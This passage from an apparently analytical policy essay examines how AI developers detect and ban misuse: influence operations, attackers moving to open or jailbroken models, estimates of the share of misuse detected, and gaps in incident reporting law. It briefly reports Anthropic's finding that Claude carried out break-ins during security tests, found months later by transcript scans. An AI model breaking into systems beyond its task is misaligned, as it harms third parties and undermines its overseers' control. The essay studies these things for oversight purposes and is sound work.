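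Counts of refusals have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, so the effort evidently didn't depend on that one answer.

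### Where banned users go

A banned user can open another account, buy access from someone else or switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI increasingly found groups using several models, so each developer may see only part of what a group is doing.

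An influence operation can also continue after its accounts are banned. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to IBI, a supposed research institute whose "sovereignty index" praises Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found that IBI's website was still publishing after the ban.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides evidence from the victims' side. On November 24, 2026, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency warned about attackers using *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets an AI model run an attack step by step. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, which are widely available, "combined with cheap,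 capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.)

Banning accounts doesn't stop people who run open models, because they have no account with the developer. It also fails against a reseller's customers, who use accounts in other names. When the developer bans one account, the reseller can supply another, and the developer may never learn who the customers are.

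The NCSC's account shows what attackers can use instead of Claude or ChatGPT. Some may have switched after a ban, while others may never have used either. Like a ban count, the "marked rise" it reports may depend partly on how much is detected. The frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so victims may recognise these attacks more often than quieter ones. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so better defences would help whichever model the attackers used.

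Other evidence suggests that switching models has become easier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws, so an attacker who needed to do that would still have been worse off leaving Claude.

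How much a ban achieves depends on how many banned users switch to another model and how much that model helps them. Suppose a developer bans 100 users, 80 of them switch, and the other model gives them 90% as much help. The group keeps 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the help it had, so the ban removes 28%. If the other model gave them only half as much help, the ban would remove 60%.

Bans can also leave a developer knowing less about an attacker, an effect these figures don't measure. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may avoid them for that reason. When a user moves to an open model, the developer can no longer see what they do or warn their victims. This is a reason to investigate before banning, as OpenAI may have done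 with the Iranian accounts, but not to leave an attacker connected while break-ins continue.

### Five figures that would help

Anthropic's 2025 espionage report describes the company's measures against misuse as "generally effective". Five figures would let a reader judge that claim.

| Figure | Why it matters | What the published reports give |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Shows whether a rise in bans reflects more misuse | Targets of one espionage campaign, but no total for misuse |
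| Share detected | Shows how much the developer misses | No figure |
| Time to detection | Shows how long an attacker can work undisturbed | About two months for the police tip |
| Return after a ban | Shows whether bans remove people or only accounts | Individual cases, such as the returning Russian operation |
| Harm to victims | Shows what the misuse led to | Some successful break-ins among about 30 targets; fact-checks and official denials |

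A developer can't count the harmful accounts it has missed, but it can estimate the share it detects by comparing two detection methods that work independently. Suppose classifiers find 60 harmful accounts, outside tips identify 50, and 20 accounts are found by both. The classifiers caught 20 of the 50 accounts in the tips, or 40%. If they also catch 40% of all harmful accounts, the total is 150. Together the two methods found 90 of those, or 60%.

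Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless users are probably more likely to end up on either list, which would make the true total higher than 150 and the true share detected lower than 60%.

The average time to detection also tends to be too low, because it includes only the cases a developer has found. An operation that has run unnoticed for two years doesn't count toward the average until someone discovers it. Developers should report how the figure changes as they discover older cases.

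Anthropic has come closest to publishing such figures for its own models' behaviour in tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

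The delay in the January case was about seven months, and the first search found three of the four incidents now on record. The incident rate depends on which total is used. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative about the danger of running security tests, because it covers tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The larger scan covered many other kinds of work, where a break-in was much less likely.

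The severity threshold for reporting also affects what readers learn. Anthropic published the results of its large scan on September 9. A month later, it reported the police tip and the other website cases, which it considered significantly less severe. The two reports are consistent, but someone who read only the first could have concluded that nothing else had gone wrong.

### What the reporting rules leave out

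Most incident rules apply to serious damage or security breaches. None of the four incidents would clearly qualify under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risks. The federal definition in GSA's clause is broader because it includes violations of use policies, but suppliers report under it only for government contracts.

The EU Code of Practice would probably cover the espionage campaign as a serious cybersecurity breach that involved the model. It probably doesn't cover the distillation campaigns, because they took the model's answers rather than its weights. The false police tip was too minor to be covered. The Code's deadlines for reporting deaths, injuries and damaged infrastructure don't fit a fake recording that frightens a city's residents about their water.

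When the EU Code does apply, it requires much of the information missing elsewhere. A signatory's report must cover when the incident began and ended, the harm and the victims, and the causes, including any safeguards that failed. This would supply two of the five figures, time to detection and harm, for each reported incident. It wouldn't supply the number of attempts or the share detected, because those cover all cases over a period, including ones that caused no serious harm. A regulator would need regular statistics as well as incident reports to get those figures.

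### Reasons for withholding data

In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some details of each case because the organisations asked it to and because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason while the weaknesses remain, but it applies less to the date of an incident or how long the company took to notice. OpenAI also didn't name the outlets that published the Iranian articles. That spares the editors who were deceived, but readers can't find out which articles came from the operation.

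Developers have a stronger reason to keep their detection methods secret, because attackers would learn from them what to avoid. Even the share of misuse they detect could help an attacker if it were low. A developer could give the current figure to a regulator in confidence and publish it a year later, when the classifiers would probably have changed.

Confidential outside review is another option. Anthropic asked METR to review the incidents independently, and METR could examine records that Anthropic wouldn't publish. While assembling transcripts for the review, Anthropic found the January break-in, which its own search had missed.

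Developers also have a more self-serving reason to publish little. A company that searches harder for misuse finds more of it, and publishing what it finds makes it look worse than a competitor that hardly searches. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts before reporting that it had found no other break-in as severe, but a company that had scanned none could also truthfully report that it had found nothing. Requiring every developer to publish how much it had searched would remove some of the advantage of searching less.
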